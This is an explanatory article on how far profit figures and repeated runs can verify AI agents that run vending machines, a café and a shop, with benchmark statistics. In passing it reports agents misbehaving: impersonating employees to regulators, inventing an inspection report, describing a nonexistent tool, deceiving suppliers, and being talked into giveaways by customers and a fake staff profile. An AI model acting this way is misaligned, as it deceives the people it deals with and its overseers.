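# How well profit, conversion rates and A/B tests verify the work of AI agents running businesses

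## What does it mean to check a business task by its result?

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, takes actions on its own to complete a task. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simplest design as a loop in which the model calls a tool, such as one that sends an email or checks a bank balance, reads the result, and chooses its next action based on that result and the task. People have begun to give such agents whole businesses to run. By August 2025 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), agents decided what to stock and when, what to charge and which suppliers to use. The best-known case is Anthropic's *Project Vend*, in which an agent ran a small office shop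 for about a month. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reported that within a year the experiment had grown into AI-run stores and cafés.

Whoever hands a business to an agent needs some way to judge the work, and the obvious way is to look at the money.

A run is one complete attempt by an agent at a business task, from the starting capital to the final count. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation for comparing models, the agent starts a run with $500 and has one simulated year to earn as much as it can from a vending machine in San Francisco. It searches for wholesalers, negotiates with them by email, moves goods from storage to the machine, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the location. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries come late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. If the agent fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten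 days in a row, it goes bankrupt and the run ends early. Otherwise, the score is the bank balance after a year, and the agent is told in its instructions that it will be judged only on that balance.

An outcome metric is a number taken from the business itself, such as its bank balance, profit or conversion rate (the share of visitors or clicks that end in a purchase). An outcome check means judging an agent by such a number without looking at what it did. The alternative is to read the work, which means going through the log of the run and judging the messages, orders, prices and decisions in it.

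A person can read the final balance of a Vending-Bench 2 run in seconds, but reading the work behind it is slow. A run produces 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the model writes 60 to 100 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one, on average about three quarters of an English word). At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 3,000 hours to read 60 million tokens. A reviewer could skip most of the text, but would first have to know which parts to skip. Other tests of agents are much shorter. A slide from an Andon Labs talk, on the site of the conference AI Engineer (2026), lists 2,000 turns for a Vending-Bench 2 run and 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks it includes.

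In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue against relying on the outcome check alone, but grant that it is "simple, scalable, and appears objective". A shop owner has a further reason to like it, because the purpose of the shop was to make money. Kirgis and colleagues consider a version of this argument, that a success counts however the agent achieved it. They answer that an evaluation has to predict how an agent will behave, while a record of one success only shows what it did. This seems right for businesses too. An owner can spend last month's profit without any statistics, but using that profit to decide whether the agent should have a second shop requires a prediction about how the agent will behave.

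### Why profit is not like a software test

Programmers rely on outcome checks every day, and these checks are mostly reliable. A software test runs a piece of code and returns a pass or a fail, and it usually gives the same result when run again on the same code. In *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software*, Kim, Khoramrokh and colleagues (2025) ran the test suite of a quantum-computing library 10,000 times on each of 23 releases. Only 62 of the 27,026 tests ever gave inconsistent results, and the median failure rate among those 62 was about nine in 10,000 runs.

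Tests at Google were less reliable in everyday practice than under those controlled conditions. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reported that about 1.5% of test runs were "flaky", meaning that the test both passed and failed on the same code, and that almost 16% of tests had some flakiness. About 84% of the switches from pass to fail involved a flaky test, so a developer who saw a new failure could not assume that anybody had broken the code.

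A profit figure depends on customers, suppliers, the season and luck as well as the agent's work. Backlund and Petersson's simulator includes such influences. It gives each product a base level of sales, adjusts it for price, day of the week, month, weather and the variety on offer, and then adds random noise. An agent with the same stock at the same prices will therefore sell different amounts in a sunny week in June and a wet week in February. A real shop is subject to all these influences and to others that no simulator's designer thought of.

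Besides outside factors such as the weather, the agent itself is a source of chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, gave coding agents the same 500 programming tasks ten times and judged the results with automated tests. The share of tasks an agent solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs, depending on the set-up. The differences persisted even when the models always picked the most probable next token, which in theory removes the randomness. The runs diverged early, often within the first few percent of the text, and small differences then grew into different strategies.

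That was across 500 separate tasks, where good and bad luck partly cancel out. A business run is one long task, in which a mistake in the first month can still cost money in the sixth.

### Three questions that one profit figure does not separate

People tend to use the same profit figure to answer three questions that each need their own kind of evidence: whether the agent did good work in this run, whether it is better than another agent, and whether a particular decision caused the gain.

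An agent's work consists of decisions it made with the information it had. If an agent orders 200 cold drinks because the forecast is sunny, and it then rains all week, the order loses money but was still sensible. Helzner (2026) notes in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* that the outcome of a choice typically depends on how uncertainty resolves, which the decision maker does not control. To tell whether the order was sensible, a judge has to know what the forecast was and what else the agent could have bought, and both are in the log.

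Results can still be evidence about decisions. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, explain when it is reasonable to use them. A judge who knows less than the decision maker did can treat a bad outcome as a hint that the odds were worse than they looked, and one who knows only the outcome can reasonably start by guessing that a bad one came from a bad decision. An owner who sees only the balance is in that position. But once the judge knows everything relevant that the decision maker knew, the outcome of that one decision is no further evidence of whether the decision was good.

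People still let the outcome affect how they rate a decision. Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate a physician's decision to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending, and found the bias even among participants who said that the outcome should not count. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from over 2,000 people, the average rating for a version of the same case was 1.66 after success and 0.88 after failure. None of these experiments involved AI agents or shops, but there is little reason to think that a reviewer who already knows the profit would be less biased when reading an agent's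 log, so it would be prudent to read the log before looking at the profit.

One agent is better than another if it would do better over many runs. Jarmak (2026) titles a section of *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* "One run is one draw", and a few draws may not be much better. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared six coding agents with three runs each. On four of six model set-ups, the gap between the best and worst agents was about as large as the gap between two runs of a single agent. Comparing two pairings of agent and model by their averages over three runs would have put the weaker one ahead in 28 to 44% of the possible draws, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Showing which agent is better therefore requires repeated runs of both under similar conditions. A close reading of one log from each can show how their methods differ, but not how often each method succeeds.

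The third question is whether the agent's decision caused the result. Say an agent raises the price of iced tea, a heat wave arrives, and profit goes up. The heat wave is a confounder, something that changed along with the agent's decision and could itself explain the result. The owner needs a comparison in which only the price differs. The standard way to get one is an A/B test, which randomly assigns customers to the old price or the new one and compares what they buy. Logs and repeated runs can't replace this comparison. The log may contain excellent reasons for the price rise, and fifty further runs may all be profitable, without showing how much the price rise contributed. Kirgis and colleagues, who favor using logs, still advise evaluators to avoid causal claims unless they have an experiment or something close to one.

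### An invented shop

We can calculate how far chance can mislead. In an invented example, an agent runs a shop with a true expected profit of $100 a week, which is the average the owner would get over an endless number of weeks under the same conditions. Profits in single weeks vary around this average, and their typical distance from it, the standard deviation, is $300.

Zero profit lies one third of a standard deviation below this shop's average. If weekly profits follow a bell curve, the shop will report a loss in about 37% of weeks, even though it is profitable on average and will remain so. A shop that loses an average of $100 a week, with the same spread, will report a profit equally often.

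The important quantity here is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. For this shop it is 3. A larger business with an expected profit of $10,000 a week and a standard deviation of $3,000 has a coefficient of variation of 0.3. It would almost never have a losing week, so its owner could learn a good deal from a single losing week.

The small shop's owner can average over several weeks instead. The uncertainty of an average, called its standard error, equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of independent results. For 36 weeks, the standard error is $300 divided by 6, or $50.

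| Independent weeks | Standard error of the average | Chance that the average is a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300 | 37% |
| 4 | $150 | 25% |
| 9 | $100 | 16% |
| 36 | $50 | 2% |

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of weeks, so halving it takes four times as many weeks. After 36 weeks, the average will land between $0 and $200 about 95% of the time, which is just about enough to tell the shop from one that breaks even. Halving the standard error to $25 would take 144 weeks.

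Comparing two agents is harder still, because both averages are uncertain. Suppose a second agent's true average in the same shop is $200 a week, twice the first agent's, and the owner watches each for 36 weeks. She uses a standard statistical test that wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time when none exists. The test's power, meaning its chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists, is about 29% here, so she would miss the difference about seven times out of ten. Reaching the customary 80% power would take roughly four times as many weeks.

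All of these figures assume that the weeks are independent, but weeks within one run are not. An agent that signed up a bad supplier in week two still has that supplier in week ten, and a slow summer lowers the results of a dozen weeks together. Even if the correlation between any two weeks is only 0.1, the standard error after 36 weeks is about $106 instead of $50, the same as 8 independent weeks would give. The stronger the correlation, the closer the 36 weeks come to being a single result. It is therefore safer to judge an agent by the number of runs than by the number of weeks, and a whole year of running one shop counts as one run.

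## What can the profit of a single agent-run shop show?

The evidence from real agent-run businesses comes from only a few runs. The best-documented ones are a set of office vending machines, a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco, and each opened once, in one place, with its own customers and staff. People have still drawn firm conclusions from them. In June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) about the machine in Anthropic's office: "I don't actually think humans can do much better." Testing that would require putting a human shopkeeper in charge of the same machine, serving the same office, more than once.

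### Anthropic's office shop

The shop in Project Vend began in early 2025 as a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, ran it for about a month under the name Claudius. The customers were Anthropic employees, who used Slack, a workplace chat program, to order and haggle. Staff from Andon Labs restocked the fridge and, without Claudius knowing, acted as its wholesaler.

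The shop lost money. Anthropic traced the steepest fall in the shop's value to a large purchase of metal cubes, which Claudius then sold for less than it had paid. It also passed up $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers.

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, weeks with a loss largely disappeared from the combined results of all locations. Anthropic commented that "the numbers largely speak for themselves". But a good deal had changed between the two sets of numbers:

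- **Model:** Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 3.7.
- **Tools:** Claudius got customer-management software, a web browser, an inventory system that displayed what each item had cost, and payment links for collecting money before it placed an order.
- **Instructions:** New prompts made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them.
- **Other agents:** A "CEO" agent named Seymour Cash supervised Claudius, and another agent designed T-shirts and other merchandise.
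- **Locations:** San Francisco got a second machine, and New York and London got one each.
- **Equipment:** Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine, which made it much easier to earn money on engraved tungsten cubes.
- **Customers:** Employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts.

Anthropic adds that there was no clean boundary between the phases, because it kept changing the set-up throughout.

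Each item on this list is a confounder for all the others. Crediting the improvement to the newer models, for example, means assuming that the tools, the prompts and the calmer customers contributed nothing. Comparing profit before and after gives a single difference, and infinitely many combinations of seven effects add up to it. Some of the effects may have been negative.

There is a deeper difficulty, which is that changes can depend on one another. Suppose that an invented shop would earn these average weekly profits with each combination of model and tools:

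| | Old tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | −$50 | −$40 |
| New model | −$40 | $150 |

An owner who changes the model and the tools at once gains $200 a week, but can't credit a fixed share of that to the model, because its effect depends on the tools. The new model adds $190 with the new tools but only $10 with the old ones, since with those it can't look up what its stock cost and keeps selling at a loss. The owner can only find this out by trying all four combinations, and Project Vend tried roughly two of them, the old model with the old tools and the new model with the new tools. With seven changes, each either made or not, there would be 128 combinations, and each would need several runs.

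Researchers call the tools and instructions around a model its scaffold. The scaffold matters when judging Claude or Gemini by a shop's profit, because another company that buys access to the same model will probably use a different scaffold. Anthropic says the new procedures, which forced Claudius to look up prices and delivery times, were among its most effective changes.

Profit can be misleading about the effect of one of these changes, such as adding the CEO agent, Seymour Cash. After it started, the number of discounts fell by about 80%, the number of giveaways halved and the business began to make money. But the log shows that the CEO approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic concluded that the business may have become profitable in spite of the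 CEO. The fall in discounts is also weak evidence that the CEO helped, because employees may have grown tired of asking for them, which would have reduced discounts under any management.

### Two headlines about one café

Andon Labs opened its café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026. An agent named Mona, running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, managed everything, and human baristas made and served the coffee. Within a month, two articles had given opposite accounts of how the business was doing. On May 12, Landymore wrote in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026) that Gemini was "inexorably" driving the café out of business. Three days later, PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026).

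The articles largely agree about sales. PYMNTS reported 44,000 kronor, about $4,659, for the first two weeks, and Landymore reported $5,700 since the opening. But the PYMNTS headline is based only on sales, while Landymore compared sales with the more than $16,000 already spent from a budget of $21,000. Andon Labs' staff hoped that high set-up costs explained the gap, and in the first month they may have been right, because a café pays for permits, equipment and its first stock before it sells anything. A sound café can therefore look like a failure if it is judged by the money left after four weeks. Sales alone can also mislead, because a crowd of curious customers can make a hopeless café look like a success.

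Some of the early income was also unlikely to recur. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If both payments arrived in the first two weeks, they made up about 27% of the takings.

After about two months, Gemini had spent about $15,000 with suppliers and made $9,000 in sales. The $6,000 difference is not an accurate measure of the café's loss, because it leaves out wages and other non-supplier payments. It also treats unused stock as money lost, and the café had plenty of unused stock because Mona had ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves.

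Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that in June a screen on the café's wall showed a balance of 18,486 kronor, down from 300,000 (about $28,000) on March 15. The drop of about $26,000 is more than four times the gap between supply costs and sales. Some of the money may come back, because PYMNTS mentions a $13,000 deposit among the agent's first tasks. The starting capital is also uncertain. Reports put it at $21,000 in May and $28,000 in June, perhaps because Andon Labs had added money in between.

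By the time of that visit, Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The barista, Kajetan Grzelczak, believed the company wanted to see how differently the new model would manage the business. He had noticed that Mona, which used to be relaxed about most things, now checked the stock down to the box and asked whether anybody had tried to sell cinnamon buns to a table.

The café's profit can't settle which model is the better manager, because a before-and-after comparison mixes the effect of the new model with everything else that changed when it took over or afterwards. Only Gemini had to pay for the opening. GPT-5.5 inherited permits, supplier accounts, trained baristas and a large stock of napkins, all of which should make its results look better. But it also took over with almost no money in the account, which makes it hard to stock a full menu, and most of the menu was unavailable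 on the day of the visit. Gemini had the spring and the attention that comes with an opening, while GPT-5.5 began in summer, when a café with outdoor tables should do well, and continued into the Swedish autumn.

The novelty had probably begun to wear off before the change of model. If the two-week and two-month figures are comparable, the café took in about $2,330 a week in its first two weeks and only about $720 a week in the next six, with Gemini in charge throughout. Without the coffee giveaway and the pastry deal, the first figure falls to about $1,700, still more than double the second. An owner who had switched models after the first two weeks would have blamed the new model for the drop.

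Sales had not recovered by November, when Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. At nine sales a day, the average customer would have to spend about 350 kronor to match the takings of the first two weeks, which is a lot for coffee and a bun. Poorer management could explain the low sales, but so could the novelty of the AI wearing off in a city with many competing cafés, and one café's accounts are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

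Chance can also distort a before-and-after comparison when nothing else has changed, because owners tend to replace a manager after a bad stretch. The invented shop from the previous section earns $100 in an average week, with a standard deviation of $300. If the owner replaces the agent with an exact copy after a week with a $200 loss, the copy's expected profit next week is still $100. Profit will therefore rise by $300 on average, even though the two agents are identical. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It may not apply to the café, since Grzelczak's account suggests that Andon Labs was curious about GPT-5.5 and not reacting to a bad month, but it will apply to many businesses whose owners look for a better model when sales are poor.

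### The accounts of Andon Market

Andon Market opened in San Francisco in April 2026 with more capital than the other businesses. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave an agent named Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, hired the staff and chose to stock books, candles, games and prints.

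The fullest accounts date from September. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, citing the magazine *Der Spiegel*, reported that the shop had about $62,000 left and had sold 800 items for about $25,000. The fees for running the model came to about $26,000, which exceeded the shop's sales even before the cost of goods. If the sales revenue went into the same account, the shop had spent about $63,000 in total, roughly 40% of it on AI.

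Those fees complicate any judgement of Luna's work. If Anthropic had charged half as much for its model, the shop would have been $13,000 better off even if the agent had made all the same decisions. A human manager's salary raises the same issue, but salaries don't usually fall by half, as model prices can when a cheaper version comes out. The fees belong in the accounts when deciding whether to keep the shop open. It would make sense to report profit both with and without them when comparing how well two models choose stock and set prices.

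By December, Andon Market had changed models too. A photograph published with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows a screen in the shop with Claude Fable 5.2 listed as the model and an unlabeled figure of $26,247.21. The figure could be the cash left, which would mean the shop had used up about another $36,000 since September, or total sales, which would mean it had sold very little since then.

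The table below sets the real businesses side by side. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Business | Model | Duration | Starting capital | Sales | Result | Help from people | Independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | About a month | – | – | Loss | Restocking, wholesale supply | 1 |
| Project Vend, phase two | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Several months | – | – | Few loss-making weeks | Deliveries, restocking, purchase checks, rescue from bad deals | Continues phase one |
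| *Wall Street Journal* machine | Claude | – | – | – | Bankrupt | Andon Labs handled hardware and software | 1 |
| Office machines, to August 2025 | Six models | – | – | Over $14,000 in total | No meaningful profit | Regular intervention, purchase approval | 7 at most, probably including Project Vend |
| Andon Café | Gemini 3.1 Pro | About two months | $21,000 or $28,000 | $9,000 | $6,000 more spent on supplies than earned | Baristas, an Andon Labs helper nearby | 1 |
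| Andon Café | GPT-5.5 | From about June 2026 | What Gemini left | – | No profit by November | As above | Continues the Gemini run |
| Andon Market | Claude Sonnet 4.6, later Fable 5.2 | Since April 2026 | $100,000 | $25,000 by September | $38,000 less cash by September | Shop staff, review by Andon Labs | 1 |

That makes about ten runs at most, spread over at least nine models. The machines from August 2025 come closest to a comparison of several models, but they stood in different offices, so any difference in their profits could come from the office.

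### Customers, publicity and helpers

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) notes that most of the company's vending machine deployments saw more than one attempt to trick the agent on most days, whereas customers don't try to talk an ordinary vending machine into a bad deal several times a day. The company welcomed the attempts as free safety testing but acknowledged that they made the deployments somewhat less realistic.

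The *Wall Street Journal*'s machine is the extreme case. When Anthropic's employees had mostly lost interest in tricking Claudius, Anthropic let the newspaper's reporters test the set-ups from both phases. The reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the machine went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). At about the same time, Claudius was making money in Anthropic's office. The two agents were closely related, but the reporters had only just started trying to trick theirs. An owner can't learn much from either result about a machine in a hospital lobby, where most people just want a drink.

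Publicity probably raises the shop's sales. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, calls Andon Market a marketing tool for Andon Labs and concedes that his own article contributes to the marketing. Thirteen days after the opening, Luna wrote in a post titled *On Running a Real Business* that "the novelty brings people in once." Some of these visitors buy nothing. Slashdot quotes a magazine reporter who watched two customers come in during the first hour of a shift and leave with free pins and stickers. Such visitors can cost the shop money, since every chat with Luna uses paid computing time.

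People also help the agents, sometimes by overruling their decisions. Luna's original plan was to have no price tags in Andon Market, so customers would have to phone it about every item. Schäfer reports that the staff overruled this and put up prices. It seems unlikely that the shop would have sold 800 items otherwise. Felix Carson, who works there, said that it was "almost like I'm running the store". An employee, possibly Carson, described Luna to Pirate Wires as "a damn near non-entity".

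The dismissal that brought the shop into the news in August had a similar history. A worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. The agent recommended letting the worker go only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the rules and reconsider the worker. People at Andon Labs then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. If a more punctual employee improves the shop's results, part of the credit belongs to Andon Labs for that reminder.

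Human help may have kept the office machines in business long enough to be measured. The *Safety Report* describes a "Happy Hour" in which an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 sold everything for $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It also sold one customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. After somebody questioned whether this was viable, the agent estimated that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,000, against $40 of revenue. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually canceled the orders. On another occasion, somebody with a fake profile of an Andon Labs employee persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out because a person still had to approve every purchase.

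None of these losses reached the accounts in full. By the agent's own estimate, one Happy Hour would have cost about 35 times the seven machines' total sales of a little over $14,000. The report's verdict that no agent made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention" therefore describes agents and their human helpers working together. That may be the right thing to measure for an owner who plans to keep the helpers, but an owner who hopes to let the agent manage money unsupervised can learn very little from it.

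People who trick the agent and the costs of opening the shop lower profit, while press coverage and human rescues raise it. Nobody has measured the size of any of these effects, so the published figures can't serve as an upper or a lower limit on what an agent can do.

### What one run can establish

A single run can be enough to reveal unexpected situations and safety problems, because one occurrence proves that something can happen. Anthropic says it set up Project Vend partly because simulations only go so far, and that the trial exposed the company to a variety of situations it had not expected. Andon Labs says it deploys agents to find safety problems before they cause widespread harm. A reporter for the news site SFGate who visited Andon Market complained, in a passage that Slashdot quotes, that the experiment "hasn't been set up to yield proper results", but this complaint arguably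 mistakes the experiment's purpose.

Single runs have already shown several things these agents can do wrong, so designers can start on remedies without waiting for more runs. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When told there was no stove, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until the baristas pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), drawing on Andon Labs' account, reports that it also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. More seriously, it impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. In the office machines, one agent invented a safety inspection report when asked for the latest one, and another described in detail a nonexistent tool for filling Amazon shopping carts.

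One run can establish successes in the same way. Running on Gemini, Mona arranged electricity and internet for the café, obtained a permit for outdoor seating, opened accounts with wholesalers and hired two baristas. This shows that at least one current agent could do these tasks, regardless of what the café later earned.

The absence of a failure is much weaker evidence. A kind of failure that occurs in one run in five has an 80% chance of not appearing in a given run, and an owner would need 14 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If someone names a kind of failure in advance and it occurs in the only run, its frequency could still be anywhere from about 5% to 100% of runs, at 95% confidence. That 5% lower bound is too high for failures that people notice afterwards and retell because they are funny, since a long run offers thousands of chances for something odd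 to happen.

Some losses can be attributed to the agent without comparing runs. When Claudius sold a cube for less than it had paid, the shop lost money on that sale because of the agent's pricing, not the weather or the season. Identifying such a loss requires the sale price and purchase cost from the shop's records, since the final balance alone doesn't show it.

Profit shows only whether this business made money with this agent, at this address, with these helpers and this much press coverage. As of the latest reports, neither the café nor Andon Market had made a profit. Losses that continue for months are unlikely to be due to bad luck in individual weeks, but quite likely to be due to a poor location or expensive computing time. Someone choosing a model for another shop needs to know the cause of the losses, though an investor can act on them without knowing it.

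For that purpose, the same kind of failure recurring in different shops may be more informative than any of the balances. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspects that Mona placed strange orders because earlier ones had dropped out of its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and it forgot having placed them. This would fit the ten separate orders that Mona sent to one supplier within 48 hours. Luna, which used a different model in a different kind of shop, forgot its own attendance policy. Claudius announced an end to discount codes and was offering them again within days. The same kind of lapse in three businesses is stronger evidence than a lapse in one, but Andon Labs helped build the software around all three agents, so the fault could lie in the models, in the memory tools or in how they work together.

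## How much do results vary when the same agent runs the same business again?

A real shop can't show how much an agent's results vary between runs, because nobody can restart it under the same conditions. Andon Labs could hand its Stockholm café back to Gemini, but it couldn't bring back the opening crowds, the spring weather or the full bank account. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) notes that a live business can't undo its losses or hold market conditions constant between runs.

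A simulation can restart a business from its first day. A number called a seed fixes the simulated market's random events, so reusing the seed gives the agent the same suppliers, holidays and tariff changes. If the final balances still differ, the difference comes from the agent, whose model chooses its words partly at random, and from the effects of those choices on the market.

Small differences between runs of a business tend to grow, because this week's sales pay for next week's stock. Suppose two runs of a shop start with $1,000, and one loses $200 on a bad order in the first week. If money invested in stock grows by 5% a week, the gap will grow to about $860 after 30 weeks. It stops growing once both runs have more cash than they can use, since extra cash doesn't increase sales from a vending machine that is already full.

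Results differ most when some of an agent's runs go bankrupt and others survive. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100,000 yuan and a simulated year to run up to four online stores. The platform holds the money from each sale for nine days, and no run could use any of its takings before day 15. Two of the five runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went bankrupt on day 17. The five runs averaged 702,000 yuan, so if the bankrupt runs ended with close to nothing, the other three averaged about 1.17 million. Most of the spread in this model's results would then come from whether it got through the first two and a half weeks.

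A mistaken belief can persist in the same way, because agents keep notes and act on them later. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao et al., 2026) describes a year-long run of a simulated online store in which Claude Opus 4.8 decided that removing weak products would send their customers to the remaining ones. The simulation gave each product separate demand, so removing one didn't send its customers to the others, but the agent cut its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322.

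Agents sometimes recover from setbacks, which makes their results vary less between runs. On day 19 of one Business Arena run, GPT-5.5 had no cash and about $90,000 tied up in stock. It sold off the slow products, paused its advertising and reset its prices. All ten of GPT-5.5's runs ended with at least their starting capital.

### Vending-Bench and its plus-or-minus figures

Results varied widely between runs of the same model in the original Vending-Bench, for which Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times in February 2025 with $500 in starting capital. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average net worth of $2,218, but its worst run ended at $476, the starting capital minus twelve daily fees of $2. In the model's shortest run, the agent assumed that goods had arrived because their delivery date had come, and it failed to stock the machine. It then declared the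 business closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI. It could have recovered by checking the storage again later in the day.

An average can also be unlike any of the individual runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash succeeded in one run out of five, and the other four failed within a few days without selling anything.

Models have since become much better at the task. In the longer Vending-Bench 2, GPT-6 Astra led in late September 2026 with an average of $15,515. By mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken it with $16,484, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Epoch AI, a research institute that republishes the scores, cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make far more, roughly $63,000 in the year.

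Andon Labs' leaderboard gives each score as an average across five runs with a plus-or-minus figure, but the label doesn't specify whether that figure is the standard deviation of the individual runs or the standard error of their average. With five runs, the standard deviation is about 2.24 times the standard error, so the table gives the coefficient of variation under both interpretations for the ten leading models in September.

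| Model | Average balance | Figure after ± | Coefficient of variation if ± is a standard deviation | Coefficient of variation if ± is a standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $1,074 | 7% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $2,094 | 19% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $1,181 | 11% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $1,338 | 14% | 31% |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | $1,604 | 18% | 40% |
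| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 | $1,084 | 13% | 29% |
| GLM-5.3 | $8,164 | $787 | 10% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | $1,367 | 17% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | $1,346 | 18% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $7,343 | $373 | 5% | 11% |

The company's other publications use both standard deviations and standard errors. The shaded bands in Backlund and Petersson's graphs extend one standard deviation to each side, while the error bars in Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a test in which agents turn photographs of apartments into floor plans, are standard errors. It therefore remains unclear which measure applies here, and anyone who uses the figures should try both readings.

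The market in Vending-Bench 2 can also differ between runs, because a language model writes the suppliers' emails and may answer the same request differently. Fan and colleagues criticize the Vending-Bench series for this, and they are right that the spread in its results mixes the agent's randomness with the simulator's.

Cost is one obstacle to more repetitions. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports six runs for each of three newer models, with average balances of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. All three also deceived suppliers, which the balances don't show. A run costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol but $810 with GPT-6 Astra, so ten runs of Astra would cost about $8,100.

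### Ten runs each in Business Arena

Business Arena, published in August 2026, has the most useful data on repeated runs. Its agent starts with $80,000 and has 30 simulated days to run a shop that buys goods from suppliers and sells them to businesses in other countries. The products, prices and delivery times come from Alibaba.com listings. The agent competes with 60 scripted sellers and pays $200 a day in overheads. If it sells without the required permits, it pays fines that start at $500 and reach at least $2,500 per sale. The score is the shop's final net worth, which counts unsold stock at 85% of its cost and money still on its way from customers at 97%, and subtracts debts.

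Pan and colleagues ran 15 models ten times each, always with the same seed. The table adds a coefficient of variation to their results.

| Model | Average final net worth | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | Runs that kept the starting capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $188,488 | $66,641 | 35% | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $168,867 | $47,185 | 28% | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $164,204 | $34,141 | 21% | 10 of 10 |
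| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $125,952 | $28,321 | 22% | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | $117,481 | $18,816 | 16% | 10 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | $112,278 | $42,644 | 38% | 8 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $93,946 | $36,729 | 39% | 4 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $93,066 | $31,759 | 34% | 6 of 10 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | $89,423 | $50,974 | 57% | 3 of 10 |
| GLM 5.2 | $55,742 | $30,921 | 55% | 1 of 10 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $52,533 | $27,568 | 52% | 1 of 10 |
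| Qwen 3.7 Max | $47,956 | $31,145 | 65% | 0 of 10 |
| MiniMax M3 | $43,064 | $35,218 | 82% | 1 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $40,804 | $46,130 | 113% | 1 of 10 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | $20,856 | $27,897 | 134% | 0 of 10 |

Of the 150 runs, 76 (51%) lost money. Only four models kept their starting capital in every run. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest average but lost money in one run, and an owner who saw only that run would have rejected it.

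An agent can also make a profit on average but lose money in most runs. Qwen 3.8 Max made an average profit of about $9,400 even though it lost money in seven of its ten runs, because a few very good runs raised the average. Claude Opus 4.8 was also profitable on average and lost money in six of ten runs. An owner who can afford many shops might accept such an agent, but an owner with one shop would probably lose money.

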